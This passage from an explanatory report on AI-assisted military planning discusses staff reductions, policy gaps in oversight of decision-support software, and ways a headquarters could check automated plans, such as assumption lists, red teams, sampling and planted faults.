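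Reducing the number of officers who review a plan can make a fault more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 12 officers has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a subtle fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is 93 per cent. With four such officers, it falls to 59 per cent. If the four are more expert and each has a 40 per cent chance, it is 87 per cent. Greater expertise therefore makes up for most of the drop in this example, but only if the remaining officers are twice as good at finding faults.

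It is less clear where the next generation of experts would come from. Richards and Arrington would cut staff most in work such as combining intelligence reports and keeping running estimates, the assessments that each staff section updates as a situation changes. Junior officers learn from that work which sensors fail in which weather. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that routine reliance on software will weaken judgement that takes a career to build. A small staff might do well for years on skills its members learned in large ones, and the loss would show only after they retired. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try their idea in one pilot headquarters first. The pilot would be a good place to measure how many faults a reduced staff finds, but a short one could not measure the effect on careers.

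### What policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. They write that such software has attracted little scrutiny, although it already shapes lethal decisions.

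Broader commitments on AI also cover automated planners. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, apply to AI in general and call for human responsibility, explainability and steps against bias. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders remain responsible for the attacks they order, whether a person or software proposed them.

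Neither the declaration nor NATO's principles set a minimum time for reviewing a plan or a limit on how many plans one officer may approve. A headquarters could train its officers, keep a person in charge of every decision and still give that person ten seconds per plan. CSET recommends that armed forces qualify the operators of decision aids and regularly certify the units that use them. This would come closer to testing whether people can find faults in plans, provided the certification includes faulty plans.

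### Checks a headquarters could use

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the assumptions and predicted enemy reactions before the plan | Dependence on a doubtful guess | Misses assumptions nobody stated | Indirect: explanations improved judgements in *Black Box Warfare* |
| Reviewers draft their own answer first | Options the software left out | Reviewers may abandon a better answer | Tested twice: helped in flight planning, but not with Weasel |
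| An independent red team attacks the plan | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Slow, and may share the planners' training | The published CADET, RAID and DASH results do not cover it |
| Reviewers read a random sample | Common faults, and good plans that the filter discarded | Usually misses rare faults | The published CADET, RAID and DASH results do not cover it |
| The headquarters logs overrides | Reviewers who approve everything | Does not show whether an override was right | CADET's trials counted edits but not their effect on quality |

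Showing the assumptions first takes little effort and raises the most important question before the reader starts to accept the plan. For the river crossing, the first lines might read: "This plan assumes that the enemy reserve takes the north road. If it takes the south road, two battalions are cut off." An officer who doubts the assumption can reject the plan in a minute. Participants in the route-planning study understood a simple written explanation better than a flowchart or annotated tables. They also trusted it most, which calls for care because a clear explanation can make a wrong plan more persuasive. The list of assumptions should come from the plan's actual inputs where possible, rather than from a language model's account of its own reasoning.

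Denzel goes further, proposing that staffs show the commander several ways of framing the problem, each with an analysis of where it fails. This suits campaign planning, where the main danger is leaving a choice unmade. In a faster fight, a red team may have time to check only the plan's most important predictions. Its members should write down their objections before discussing them, since the discussions in MDC2 strengthened wrong views about as often as they distracted.

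Reviewing a random sample of plans can show whether flaws are common in a batch, but it can easily miss a rare error in the plan that the commander picks. If 30 per cent of 300 plans are flawed, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly reveal the problem. If only three of the 300 contain a disastrous error, the sample has about a 19 per cent chance of including any of them. An officer should therefore review the chosen plan in full and sample the discarded ones. Twenty minutes spent reviewing 20 discarded plans would show whether the filter regularly rejects plans that officers would have preferred.

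Logging overrides takes almost no effort, but a log, like the counts of edits in CADET's trials, does not show how many entries in a plan were wrong. A headquarters can plant faults in plans to find out how many its reviewers miss. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. If a training officer hides 20 unsuitable sensors in a week's practice plans and the reviewers find 12, they are catching about 60 per cent of faults of that kind. Planted faults also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when the software is usually right.

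Wilcox and Metcalf want planners' training to include breaking the models, so that planners see how the software fails before they depend on it. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. Neither source reports a test of its proposal, and the Weasel result suggests that a pause to think may not be enough if officers then defer to the software.

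A brigade with four hours for wargaming, comparison, decision and orders could still fit in a serious 70-minute review. Officers might spend 10 minutes writing down the enemy reactions they fear most, 10 comparing these with the plan's assumptions, 30 on a red-team attack and 20 on a sample of discarded plans, while a checking program tests ranges and fuel. Wilcox and Metcalf add that a person, not the machine, will brief the plan and be responsible for the consequences. As part of the review, the staff could have that officer give the briefing without the software and explain why the 2nd Battalion is going to the north road.
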